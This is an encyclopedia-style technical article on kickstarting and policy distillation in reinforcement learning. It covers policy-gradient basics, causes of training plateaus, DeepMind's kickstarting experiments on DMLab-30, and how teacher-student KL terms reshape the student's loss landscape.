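# Kickstarting and iterated distillation in reinforcement learning

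## Policies, rewards and why training gets stuck

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts, its surroundings return a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kickstarting and iterated distillation are related methods for continuing RL in a second network once a first one has stopped improving. The second network, the student, learns to reproduce the behaviour of the first, the teacher, and also trains on reward, either at the same time or afterwards. Researchers at DeepMind introduced kickstarting in 2018 for agents that act in simulated 3D worlds. By 2025 and 2026, developers of language models were running cycles of RL and distillation on a similar principle.

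The central idea is to keep a network's behaviour and discard its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that produce that behaviour. This is possible because many different settings of the weights produce nearly the same behaviour. Long training can improve the behaviour while leaving the weights in a state from which further training gains little. One can then copy the behaviour into a network that starts from random weights, or into a language model that has had no RL, and resume RL there. Whether this helps depends on what was blocking progress. A perfect copy takes the same actions as its teacher with the same probabilities, so it earns the same reward. If it later does better under the same training, the new weights must be the reason.

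The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's "iterated distillation and amplification" is a different proposal with a similar name. In his proposal, a person working with copies of a model produces the answers used to train the next model.

### Policies and policy gradients

A policy is a rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in a situation. At every step the agent samples an action from these probabilities, and the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward. The sequence of situations, actions and rewards is called a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less: R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. RL searches for the network weights that maximize the expected return.

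Policy-gradient methods sample trajectories from the current policy and shift the weights a little after each batch. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes the update for an action as the direction in weight space that makes the action more probable, multiplied by a number for how well the action turned out. That number is usually the advantage, which is the return after the action minus the policy's average return from that situation. The update makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Subtracting the average leaves the expected update unchanged but makes the estimate far less noisy.

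The simplest case has one situation and one adjustable score, or logit, for each action. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For this case Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient for the logit of action a as

π(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

where π(a) is the action's current probability, r(a) its reward and r̄ the average reward under the policy. Because of the factor π(a), the logit of an action that the policy almost never takes hardly moves, however good the action is.

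A language model fits the same scheme. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the trajectory is a complete answer. In mathematics or programming, a checker can compare the answer with a known solution, or run the code, and return a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Developers normally set γ to 1. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, samples a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets that same advantage. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

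### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Three quantities describe how spread out a policy is and how far it lies from another. The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. For language models, researchers average it over the tokens of sampled answers. The cross-entropy between a teacher T and a student S, −Σ T(a) log S(a), measures how improbable the teacher's typical actions are under the student. Subtracting the teacher's own entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from T to S:

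D(T‖S) = Σ T(a) log(T(a)/S(a)).

The KL divergence between the teacher's and student's policies is zero only when the two policies agree. The teacher's entropy does not depend on the student's weights, so changing those weights to lower the cross-entropy lowers the divergence by the same amount.

The order of the two policies matters. If the teacher chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the student with 0.99 and 0.01, the cross-entropy is 2.31 and the teacher's entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), so D(T‖S) is 1.61. The reverse divergence, D(S‖T), is only 0.64 because it weights the actions by the student's probabilities. If the student's second probability falls to 0.001, D(T‖S) rises to 2.76 but D(S‖T) only to 0.69, close to its maximum for this teacher. D(T‖S) therefore penalises a student heavily for dropping an action the teacher takes, while D(S‖T) penalises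 that much less and mainly penalises the student for taking actions the teacher avoids.

Many RL algorithms add a bonus for high entropy to keep the agent trying different actions. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this bonus amounts to penalising the agent's policy for diverging from one that picks actions uniformly at random. Kickstarting replaces that uniform policy with a trained teacher.

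### Fine-tuning, rejection sampling and pass@k

A base model is a language model that has been pre-trained on a large body of text but not yet fine-tuned. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first step of post-training in Lambert's account, continues to train the model to predict the next token, but on chosen examples such as worked solutions. The loss is again a cross-entropy, with the example text in place of the teacher. When another model wrote the examples, SFT is a form of distillation in which the student is trained on the tokens the teacher sampled, not the probabilities it sampled them from.

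Rejection sampling is one way to obtain such examples. In the procedure Lambert describes, a model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and SFT then trains on either the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. For problems with checkable answers, the checker can score them instead.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@k for large k also counts problems the policy solves only occasionally, which matter because RL can reinforce those successes.

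### Four causes of a plateau

A plateau is a stretch of training in which reward stops rising, whatever the cause. A stalled run is not necessarily "stuck in a local optimum", although people often describe it that way. At a local optimum, no small change to the policy would improve it, but a distant policy earns more. In the simplest setting, where a softmax policy has a separate logit for every action in every situation and gradients are exact, Mei and colleagues proved that policy gradient doesn't get stuck this way and reaches the best policy under mild conditions. The shortfall in reward eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates.

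The policy can take a long time to reach the best action. In an example from Mei and colleagues, three actions pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so the average reward is 0.149. By the formula above, the gradient for the second-best action's logit is 0.05 × 0.751 ≈ 0.038, while the gradient for the best action's logit is only 0.01 × 0.851 ≈ 0.009. The policy quickly moves towards the second-best action and stays there, because the best action's advantage is now multiplied by a probability close to zero. The worst action's remaining probability slows the escape further by keeping the average reward below 0.9, so the second-best action still looks better than average and its logit keeps rising. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, count more than 7,000 updates before the policy escapes. During those updates,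 the reward makes the policy look stuck in a local optimum, although this problem has none.

True local optima can appear once actions share parameters, as they do in any neural network. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes a case of learning from logged data, with a single situation and fixed rewards, where the number of local maxima grows exponentially with the number of actions. Mei and Osband constructed a suboptimal resting point for their modified gradient under shared parameters, but when they used that gradient to train a small network on an image task, it still recovered from bad starting points faster than a network trained with the ordinary gradient. These constructions prove that traps can exist, but not how often large networks get stuck in them.

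Learning also stops when rewards are too rare, but for a different reason. Under GRPO, a group of answers that are all wrong has no variation in reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem (*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, 2025). *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single answer is right. With groups of eight, this is 99% at p = 0.5 and 0.8% at p = 0.001. The expression is symmetrical, so problems that the model always solves also drop out of training. Scoring the individual steps of an answer doesn't solve this. According to *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), such methods credit a step with the change it makes to the chance of success, so a step gets no credit if that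 chance is zero both before and after it. In these cases a better policy may be quite close to the current one, but the samples contain no evidence of it.

Training can also stop a model from exploring. RL reinforces the answers that scored well, so probability concentrates on them and the alternatives stop appearing in the samples. In one search agent's run, recorded in *What Broke & Why* (2026), entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found the same pattern in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Averaged over runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. Accuracy R closely followed the curve R = −a·e^H + b, with a and b fitted to each model and dataset, which implies a ceiling of b − a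 when entropy H reaches zero. They attribute the fall in entropy to tokens that are already probable and have a high advantage. Reinforcing these tokens lowers entropy, whereas reinforcing a rare token with a high advantage raises it.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the curve is not universal. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus, which rose quickly at first and then flattened. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) also reports continued improvement when experimenters control entropy directly. These interventions are good evidence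 that lost exploration causes some plateaus. Entropy is still a poor indicator of performance. In the runs that Jin and colleagues compared, its rank correlation with average accuracy ranged from 0.63 on an instruction-following test to −0.89 on a coding benchmark, and was 0.05 on AIME 2025.

The remaining cause is that the network itself can lose plasticity. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) defines this as being unable to optimise its objective as effectively as a randomly initialised network, and adds that the loss need not be permanent. It also affects language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on repeated cycles of eight languages and tested after each cycle how quickly they could learn Vietnamese. All of them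 eventually got worse at it, the smallest after the first cycle and an 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. The experiment covered pre-training, not RL, and because the decline began later in larger models, it is uncertain how much the effect matters in a comparatively short RL run on a model with billions of parameters.

In a study closer to that case, *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then applied RL to both versions. Before RL, the overtrained 32-pass model was marginally better on the MATH-500 benchmark, with a pass@1 of 15.8% against 15.2%. But it gained less from RL, and its weights moved less even though its gradients were larger. Liu and colleagues attribute this to lost plasticity. The overtrained model also began RL with lower entropy (0.024 against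 0.184) and a smaller gap between pass@k and pass@1, so lost exploration would also predict a smaller gain, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

There are other causes besides these four. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained simulated robots under added noise and found that in the hardest settings, unstable estimates of future reward did more damage than any gradual loss of plasticity.

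A flat reward curve alone does not show why an agent has stopped improving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (Nikishin, Oh and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with agents playing Atari games. Partway through training, the researchers froze the last layers of the network, added the output of a freshly initialised copy of those layers, and subtracted the output of a frozen duplicate of that new copy. The two new copies cancel at first, so the agent's predictions do not change. The number of trainable weights also stays the same, but learning now happens in new weights. In Phoenix, where the original agent had stalled completely, the intervention doubled its final score. In Assault, the agent had also stalled, but the intervention made no difference. Nikishin and colleagues found that at around 2,800 points Assault enters a phase that requires an action that had been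 useless until then. The intervention does not make the agent more likely to try that action, because the new weights start by reproducing the old behaviour.

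## 2015 to 2018: from copying a policy to kickstarting a new one

In 2015, researchers copied policies to make networks smaller or to merge several into one, not to revive agents that had stopped improving. The student networks did not train on reward in the tasks they learned by copying. In 2018, kickstarting combined copying and RL in a single training run.

### Smaller networks and merged ones

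The first teachers were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which had learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. A DQN predicts the return that would follow each action, rather than outputting action probabilities, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained one DQN per game, froze its weights, and recorded the screens and its predicted returns as it played. A student that started from random weights then learned from these recordings, with no reward in its loss.

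They tried three losses on students of the same size as the teacher. The first made the student match the predicted returns, and the second made it pick the teacher's best action. The third turned the predictions into probabilities with a softmax and minimised the KL divergence from the teacher's policy to the student's. On the game Breakout, these students reached 34%, 78% and 95% of the teacher's score. Matching the returns works badly because different actions often have almost the same predicted return, so a small error can change which one ranks highest. For the third loss, they divided the predictions by a "temperature" of 0.01 before applying the softmax. If two actions have predicted returns of 2.00 and 2.03, a plain softmax gives them probabilities of about 49% and 51%, but dividing by 0.01 changes these to about 5% and 95%.

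The copies could be much smaller than the originals. The teacher DQNs had about 1.7 million weights. Over ten games, students with 428,000 weights averaged 108% of their teachers' scores, students with 113,000 averaged 102%, and students with 62,000 averaged 84%. Small DQNs trained directly by RL had done considerably worse than large ones. Rusu and colleagues speculated that a DQN needs the extra size because it has to represent a series of policies during training, while a student has to represent only the final one. This is an early form of the argument that long RL training burdens a network in ways that a fresh copy avoids.

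Distillation could also merge several policies into one network. A student that copied three DQNs, each trained on a different game, reached 116.9% of their scores, while a DQN of the same size trained by RL on all three games at once reached 83.5%. For ten games, a student four times as large as one teacher reached 89.3% of the teachers' scores, ranging from 32% on Space Invaders to 155% on Seaquest. In preliminary runs, a DQN trained by RL on all ten games did no better than chance on most of them.

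Some students outscored their teachers although they had never trained on reward. Rusu and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, in which a copy tends to learn the general pattern of the teacher's choices without some of the teacher's accidental errors. Because part of a gain over the teacher can come from copying, the gain alone doesn't show that RL has started working again in the new network.

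### Letting the student act

Rusu and colleagues trained their students only on situations that the teachers had reached. When such a student plays by itself, a small mistake can lead to a screen that the teacher never visited, where the student has had no guidance. In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) let the student choose the actions during training, while an expert DQN for each game supplied target probabilities for whatever screens came up. They found that this gave the best results. They also used earlier imitation learning theory to show that the student's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the length of the game, whereas it can grow with the square of the length if the expert chooses the actions.

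*Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) later compared training on the student's own trajectories with training on the teacher's in 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds. Students trained on their own trajectories matched the teacher better in the situations they reached, which are the ones that matter once the student acts alone or goes on to RL. A teacher that nearly always takes the same action in a given situation visits few situations, so recordings of its play contain little of what it learned to do elsewhere.

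Parisotto and colleagues trained a student the same size as a single expert to play eight games. On seven of them, the student's best score was between 63% and 108% of the expert's best. On Seaquest, where the expert played poorly, it was 24%. The student's scores leveled off after about 5 million frames per game, while the experts had trained for up to 50 million.

Parisotto and colleagues continued with RL after the copying, but only on games the student had not seen. They took a larger student that had learned 13 games, removed its output layer, and used the remaining weights as the starting point for a new DQN. After 4 million frames of Breakout, this DQN averaged 271 points, against 102 for one that started from random weights. In Robotank, the transferred weights slowed learning.

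In Krull, another of the new games, every DQN settled on the same odd strategy whatever weights it started from, because the game's rewards led to it. Krull is a series of minigames, and in one of them almost random jumping on a spiderweb earns a very large reward. The agents deliberately lost a life in the opening minigame, ran to the spiderweb and jumped in its corner until the spider ended the game. Parisotto and colleagues call this a local maximum that is easy to enter and very hard to leave. None of these agents had copied a Krull player, so the result concerns only a change of starting weights.

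*Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) made distillation part of RL training. It trains a separate policy for each of several tasks and one shared policy. The shared policy learns by distillation to imitate the average of the task policies. Each task policy maximises its own reward minus a penalty for diverging from the shared policy, and some versions add an entropy bonus. A skill learned in one task can then spread to the others. For example, in a toy world of two rooms joined by a corridor, the shared policy learned to keep walking in the same direction along the corridor, which helped with every task whose goal lay in the far room.

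On eight 3D mazes, Distral learned faster and ended with higher scores than agents without the shared policy. On eight laser tag tasks, which were more varied, it was not significantly better than training a separate agent for each. The versions without an entropy bonus improved quickly but levelled off early, which Teh and colleagues attribute to too little exploration. They say they tie the networks together through their policies rather than their weights because an action probability has meaning by itself, while an individual weight in a deep network usually does not.

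In the basic form of Distral, reward trains the task policies, and the shared policy learns only by imitating them. In versions where the shared network is also part of each task policy, reward changes its weights too. The shared policy is meant to transfer skills between the task policies. Kickstarting reverses these roles, since the teacher stays fixed and the student is the agent trained with reward.

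### The kickstarting algorithm

Kickstarting needs a trained teacher, whose weights stay frozen, and a student with random weights. The two networks can have different architectures, because the method compares only their action probabilities. Training repeats four steps:

1. The student acts in the environment, sampling actions from its own policy and collecting rewards.
2. The teacher network receives the same observations and computes the probabilities with which it would have taken each action. It does not act.
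3. The algorithm computes an ordinary RL loss from the student's rewards, and the cross-entropy from teacher to student at every step of the trajectory.
4. It adds the two, multiplying the cross-entropy by the distillation weight λ, and updates the student's weights to reduce the total.

In symbols, the loss at update k is

L = L_RL + λₖ × (−Σ T(a) log S(a)),

where T(a) and S(a) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for action a in the situation the student has reached. With λ at zero this is ordinary RL, and with a very large λ it is close to Actor-Mimic. In between, the student gets a correction from the teacher at every step, including long stretches in which it earns nothing, while any rewards it does earn pull it towards actions that pay, whether or not the teacher would take them.

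The RL part comes from *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), a system for training on many machines at once. Many "actor" processes run the policy in copies of the environment and send their trajectories to a central learner, which updates the network. Because an actor's copy of the policy may be a few updates old, the learner reweights the data to correct for the difference. The network has a second output, called the critic, which predicts the return and provides the baseline for the advantage. The teacher term applies only to the action probabilities, so the student has to learn its own critic from reward.

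A student that follows both the teacher and the reward may never converge. Czarnecki and colleagues constructed a small example in which combining the teacher term with the reward makes the policy oscillate forever, and they note that in practice researchers often mask the problem by lowering the learning rate or stopping early. Setting λ to zero after a certain point removes the conflict. Schmitt and colleagues intended this from the start, because they wanted the student to end as an independent agent that maximises only its own reward.

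### How λ falls

The simplest way to reduce λ is on a fixed schedule, such as linearly from 1 to 0 over the first two billion frames. Finding a good schedule takes trial and error, and each trial can require a training run of several billion frames. If each task has its own teacher, each teacher also has its own λ.

Schmitt and colleagues mostly left the choice to population based training (PBT), a method for adjusting hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) during training. In the RL experiments in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train 10 to 80 agents in parallel, each with its own weights and hyperparameters. Every few million steps, an agent compares its recent rewards with those of another. If the other agent's are significantly higher, it copies that agent's weights and hyperparameters, then changes the hyperparameters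 slightly, for instance by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2. Repeating this throughout training produces a hyperparameter schedule without anyone designing it by hand.

On 15 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment, PBT with 40 agents averaged 106% of human performance, while a random search with the same number of agents averaged 93%. Changing the settings during training mattered, since agents that used PBT's final settings from start to finish did less well. But PBT always favours the current leaders, and Jaderberg and colleagues warn that a population of ten or fewer can get stuck in a local optimum.

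In kickstarting, PBT tunes λ along with the learning rate and the strength of the entropy bonus. It selects agents by reward, not by how closely they resemble the teacher. Early on, when the teacher is much better than the student, following it raises the reward. Later, following the teacher holds the student back, so agents with a lower λ earn more reward and spread through the population.

### One small teacher

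Schmitt and colleagues tested kickstarting on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab. The tasks include finding objects in mazes, foraging in natural-looking terrain, following written instructions, taking memory and visual search tests from psychology, and playing laser tag against scripted bots. One network has to learn all 30 without being told which task it is playing. The score for a task is (s − r)/(h − r), where s is the agent's result, r is a random agent's and h is a human's. In one maze task, Espeholt and colleagues report 7.7 points for a random agent, 267.5 for a human and 209.4 for an agent trained on that task alone, so that agent scores 78%. Scores above 100% count as 100%, so an agent can't make up for failing one task by being superhuman at another. The final figure is the average over the 30 tasks.

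The experiments used a small network with two convolutional layers, which process the image, and a large one with 15. The difference in total size was modest, at 1.2 million weights against 1.6 million. Agents trained for 10 billion frames, and the published scores are averages over the three best agents in each population. The frame counts in the IMPALA experiments are for a single agent, so a population of 24 uses 24 times as many frames.

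In the first experiment, a small agent taught a large one. The student finished with a score of 56.9, compared with 39.7 for its teacher and 51.9 for a large agent trained from scratch. It matched the teacher after about one billion frames, and by two billion frames, PBT had reduced λ to almost zero.

| Large agent | Score at 1 billion frames | At 2 billion | At 10 billion | Frames needed to reach 50 |
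|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 31.1 | 37.5 | 51.9 | 8.14 billion |
| With one small teacher | 39.4 | 42.4 | 56.9 | 5.31 billion |
| With an expert teacher for each task | 51.0 | 61.3 | 73.8 | 0.85 billion |

The student beat its teacher by 17.2 points, but most of that came from its better network. A large agent trained from scratch beat the small teacher by 12.2 points, which leaves 5.0 for kickstarting. That agent was still improving, gaining about two points in its last two billion frames, so the 5.0 points are the difference between the two large agents on the same training budget.

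These frame counts also leave out the teacher's training. The student reached a score of 50 in 5.3 billion frames, compared with 8.1 billion for the agent trained from scratch, but the teacher had already used 10 billion. A laboratory that already has a trained agent does save frames, but training a teacher for the purpose would have brought the total to 15.3 billion.

Schmitt and colleagues also used a large agent to teach another large one. That student did better than the one with the small teacher, though they report the result only as a curve. This is their closest equivalent to restarting an agent in a fresh network of the same kind. But they compared the student with agents trained from scratch, not with the teacher trained for another 10 billion frames, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of new weights from the benefit of more training.

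### How long to follow the teacher

Schmitt and colleagues repeated the small-teacher experiment with different settings of λ to find out how much the schedule matters. The second column of the table below gives the average λ multiplied by the number of frames, in billions, for which it applied, as a rough measure of the teacher's total influence.

| λ | Total influence | Score at 1 billion frames | Score at 10 billion |
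|---|---|---|---|
| 1, falling to 0 by 1 billion frames | 0.5 | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| 1, falling to 0 by 2 billion | 1 | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| 2, falling to 0 by 1 billion | 1 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| 1, falling to 0 by 4 billion | 2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| 2, falling to 0 by 2 billion | 2 | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| 2, falling to 0 by 4 billion | 4 | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Constant at 1 | 10 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 20 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
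| Chosen by PBT | – | 39.4 | 56.9 |

After one billion frames, the schedules give almost the same results because every student has roughly caught up with the teacher. By the end, they differ by 20 points. With a constant λ, the teacher term keeps the student on a plateau near the teacher's level, even though the student trains on reward throughout and its network is capable of much more. The final score is highest at a total influence of about 1 and falls steadily beyond that. Two of the slower schedules end slightly below the agent trained from scratch.

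Following the teacher for too long seems to have made the later RL less productive, so lost time does not fully explain the poor results of the slower schedules. When λ fell from 2 to 0 over two billion frames, the student had eight billion frames of ordinary RL left, starting from a score of about 40, and it ended at 51.5. The agent trained from scratch took 3.3 billion frames to reach 40, but it ended at 51.9 with only 6.7 billion left. Schmitt and colleagues do not investigate why. They give one figure per schedule and no repeated runs, so a difference of a point or two may be chance, but the gap of at least six points between the three quickest schedules and the other fixed ones is less likely to be.

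PBT did worse than the three best fixed schedules but better than the other five, and it has the advantage of needing no search. Someone who chose a schedule by hand without running all eight could easily have picked one that made kickstarting look useless.

Withdrawing the teacher has caused problems in other work too. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested several earlier methods for learning from an existing policy on Atari games. The methods either gave small improvements over a student without a teacher or lost performance as the teacher was withdrawn.

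### Expert teachers

Much larger gains came from using a different teacher for each task. Schmitt and colleagues trained expert agents on single tasks, and the student learned from whichever expert matched the task it was playing. With large experts, the student ended at 73.8, compared with 51.9 for the agent trained from scratch. It reached a score of 50 after 0.85 billion frames, 9.58 times fewer than the agent trained from scratch needed, and passed 70 after 4.27 billion, which the other agent never did. These counts again leave out the frames used to train the experts. PBT could set a separate λ for each expert, but a single λ for all of them, also adjusted by PBT, worked almost as well.

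The most striking result came from laser tag with one opponent, where the agent has to find a single bot somewhere in a maze before it can score. Encounters are so rare that neither the agent trained from scratch nor the expert trained only on that task learned anything. The kickstarted student learned the task quickly by copying the skill of another expert and applying it to the single opponent. That expert had become good at a version with three bots, where rewards are more frequent. PBT quickly reduced λ for the one-bot expert to zero, so the student stopped following it.

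Of the causes of a plateau, this case belongs with rewards that are too rare. The student needed a policy that occasionally hit the bot, and the three-bot expert supplied one. A fresh network that copied only the failed one-bot expert would have had nothing useful to start from. A separate teacher is not the only way to get such transfer, either. Espeholt and colleagues report almost the same pattern among their own experts, with −0.1 points on the small one-bot map and 19.1 on the small three-bot map. But their best agent trained on all 30 tasks together scored 2.5 and 11.3, so it had picked up a little of both without any teacher. (Humans score 18.6 and 31.5.)

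In a navigation task, the student learned to use memory, although the teacher term did not directly train this ability. The agent has to find a goal in a maze several times, starting from a new random place each time, while the maze and the goal stay the same. An agent that cannot remember the layout cannot score above 300. The agent trained from scratch never passed that limit, but the expert and the student did. The teacher had supplied only action probabilities, but to predict what the expert would do after a restart, the student had to remember what it had seen before, and this was enough to make it develop a memory.

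Finally, Schmitt and colleagues trained a student of the same architecture only on the experts' action probabilities, without reward, much as in policy distillation and Actor-Mimic. The kickstarted students did clearly better, and their lead grew during training. Since the teachers were the same, the difference came from adding reward and letting the teachers' influence change. Both were necessary, as kickstarted students with a constant λ also did poorly. Reward was therefore of limited use to a student that still had to imitate its teachers.

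### Faster research as the aim

Schmitt and colleagues proposed kickstarting as a way to speed up research. A laboratory developing agents has many older ones, but normally has to train each new design from scratch. If the best existing agent can teach the new one, researchers find out sooner whether the design is good. Researchers usually try an idea on a small network before scaling it up, so the first experiment used a small network to teach a large one. Schmitt and colleagues did not claim that kickstarting rescues agents from bad solutions. That interpretation came later.

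Two remarks in the paper point in that direction. Schmitt and colleagues compare the falling λ to continuation methods, which start with an easier version of an optimisation problem and gradually change it into the real one. In the conclusion, they suggest that the approach might produce complex agents that could not be trained from scratch without "their particular ancestral lineage". Their own experiments stop after one generation of students. In later work on game agents, each student went on to teach the next.

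## How a teacher changes the student's loss landscape

A loss landscape is the training loss pictured as a surface over all possible settings of a network's weights. Training moves downhill on this surface and almost stops where it is flat, because the gradient there is close to zero. Kickstarting adds a second surface, the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which can be steep where the reward surface is flat. We can work out the benefits and drawbacks of this addition using a problem with one situation and two actions.

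### One rare action

Suppose the better action pays 1, the other pays 0.5, and the student picks the better one with probability p = 0.001. Its average reward is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005. By the policy-gradient formula, reward pushes the better action's logit up by

p × (r − r̄) = 0.001 × (1 − 0.5005) ≈ 0.0005.

For the teacher term, the quantity to increase is Σ T(a) log S(a). Raising the logit of one action by a small amount raises the log of that action's probability by 1 − S(a) times that amount, and lowers the log of every other action's probability by S(a) times it. Weighting these changes by the teacher's probabilities and adding them up gives a push of

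λ × (T(a) − S(a)).

With λ = 1 and a teacher that picks the better action 90% of the time, the teacher's push is 0.9 − 0.001 ≈ 0.9, about 1,800 times the push from reward. It is larger because it isn't multiplied by the student's small probability of picking that action, as the reward's push is. The loss therefore slopes in the region that was flat.

With exact gradients and a step size of 1, training on reward alone takes about 1,000 updates to raise the probability of the better action from 0.1% to 50%. Adding the teacher term reduces this to four. A poor teacher would help almost as much at this stage, because all but about 14 of the 1,000 updates are spent raising the probability from 0.1% to 10%. Even a teacher that picks the better action only 10% of the time would eliminate most of those updates.

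In practice, RL estimates its gradients from samples, which widens the gap. A student at p = 0.001 tries the better action about once in 1,000 attempts and learns nothing about it from the other attempts. The teacher term provides a training signal for every action in each situation, including actions the student did not try.

### Where training settles at a fixed λ

Once the student has left the flat region, the teacher term starts to work against the reward. At the best compromise between them, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This means that r(a) + λT(a)/S(a) has the same value, μ, for every action the teacher might take, and rearranging gives

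S(a) = λT(a) / (μ − r(a)),

with μ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the good teacher and λ = 1, μ is about 1.966. The better action gets 0.9/0.966, or 93.2%, and the other gets 0.1/1.466, or 6.8%. At λ = 0.1 the better action gets 98.3%.

When the teacher gives the better action a probability of only 0.1, a student trained with λ = 1 stops at 17.1%. More training will not change this, because the student has already reached the optimum of its training loss. The same teacher that sped up the student's escape from 0.1% now keeps it from improving further. Lowering λ to 0.1 moves the optimum to 82.4%, and lowering it to 0.01 moves it to 98.2%.

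*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the general version for answers that are either right or wrong and any imperfect reference policy that is sometimes right. At any fixed λ above zero, the optimal policy is more accurate than the reference but less than 100% accurate. Its accuracy approaches 100% as λ goes to zero and the reference's accuracy as λ grows. This is consistent with Schmitt and colleagues' observation that, with a constant λ, the student plateaued slightly above the teacher's level.

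Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing λ by ten. A λ of 1 can therefore be weak in one task and overwhelming in another, which is one reason good schedules are hard to guess.

The formula also describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which lowers λ automatically. Its network proposes moves, and a tree search tries them out in simulation. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) proves that the share of simulations each move receives approximately follows the fixed-λ optimum, with the network as the teacher and the search's estimates of each move's value as the rewards. The corresponding λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so the network's proposals have less influence as the search accumulates evidence.

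Czarnecki and colleagues tested flawed teachers in 1,000 random grid worlds, changing the teacher's preferred action in a quarter of situations. Students that only copied this teacher levelled off at roughly 2 to 4 points, and those that also learned from reward levelled off at about 6.5. The latter reached about 7 when the teacher term applied only in situations where the teacher's expected return was higher than the student's, which requires good estimates of both returns. Another test used a corridor with a reward at one end and a penalty at the other. The teacher always walked towards the penalty, and every method that copied its policy failed.

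The student still learned with one method in that test, which uses the teacher's critic but not its actions. At each step, the student gets extra reward for any increase in the return the critic predicts. These extra rewards add up to a constant over a whole trajectory, so they leave the best policy unchanged however bad the critic is. With an optimal teacher, though, the student learned much more slowly this way than by copying.

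### Forward and reverse KL

Kickstarting's cross-entropy term amounts to a penalty on the forward divergence, D(T‖S). Many language-model methods instead penalise the reverse divergence, D(S‖T), between the model and a reference policy, often the model as it was before RL. The optimum is then

S(a) ∝ T(a) × exp(r(a)/λ),

where T is the reference. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives both optima for language models, with whole answers in place of single actions. In the two-action problem, they give the better action these probabilities:

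| Teacher's probability for the better action | λ | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 17.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 82.4% | 94.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 80.0% | 12.9% |

The last row matters most for a student that is supposed to surpass its teacher. Reverse KL mainly penalises actions the teacher avoids, and if the teacher's probability for an action is exactly zero, no reward can offset the penalty for taking it. Under forward KL with λ = 0.1, the student can assign 80% probability to an action the teacher never takes.

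The forward and reverse penalties also differ in how fast they move a student out of a flat region. The student's own probability multiplies the push from the reverse penalty, as it does the push from reward. For the student at 0.001 and the good teacher, the reverse penalty pushes the better action's logit up by about 0.009, which is 18 times the push from reward but a hundredth of the push from the forward penalty.

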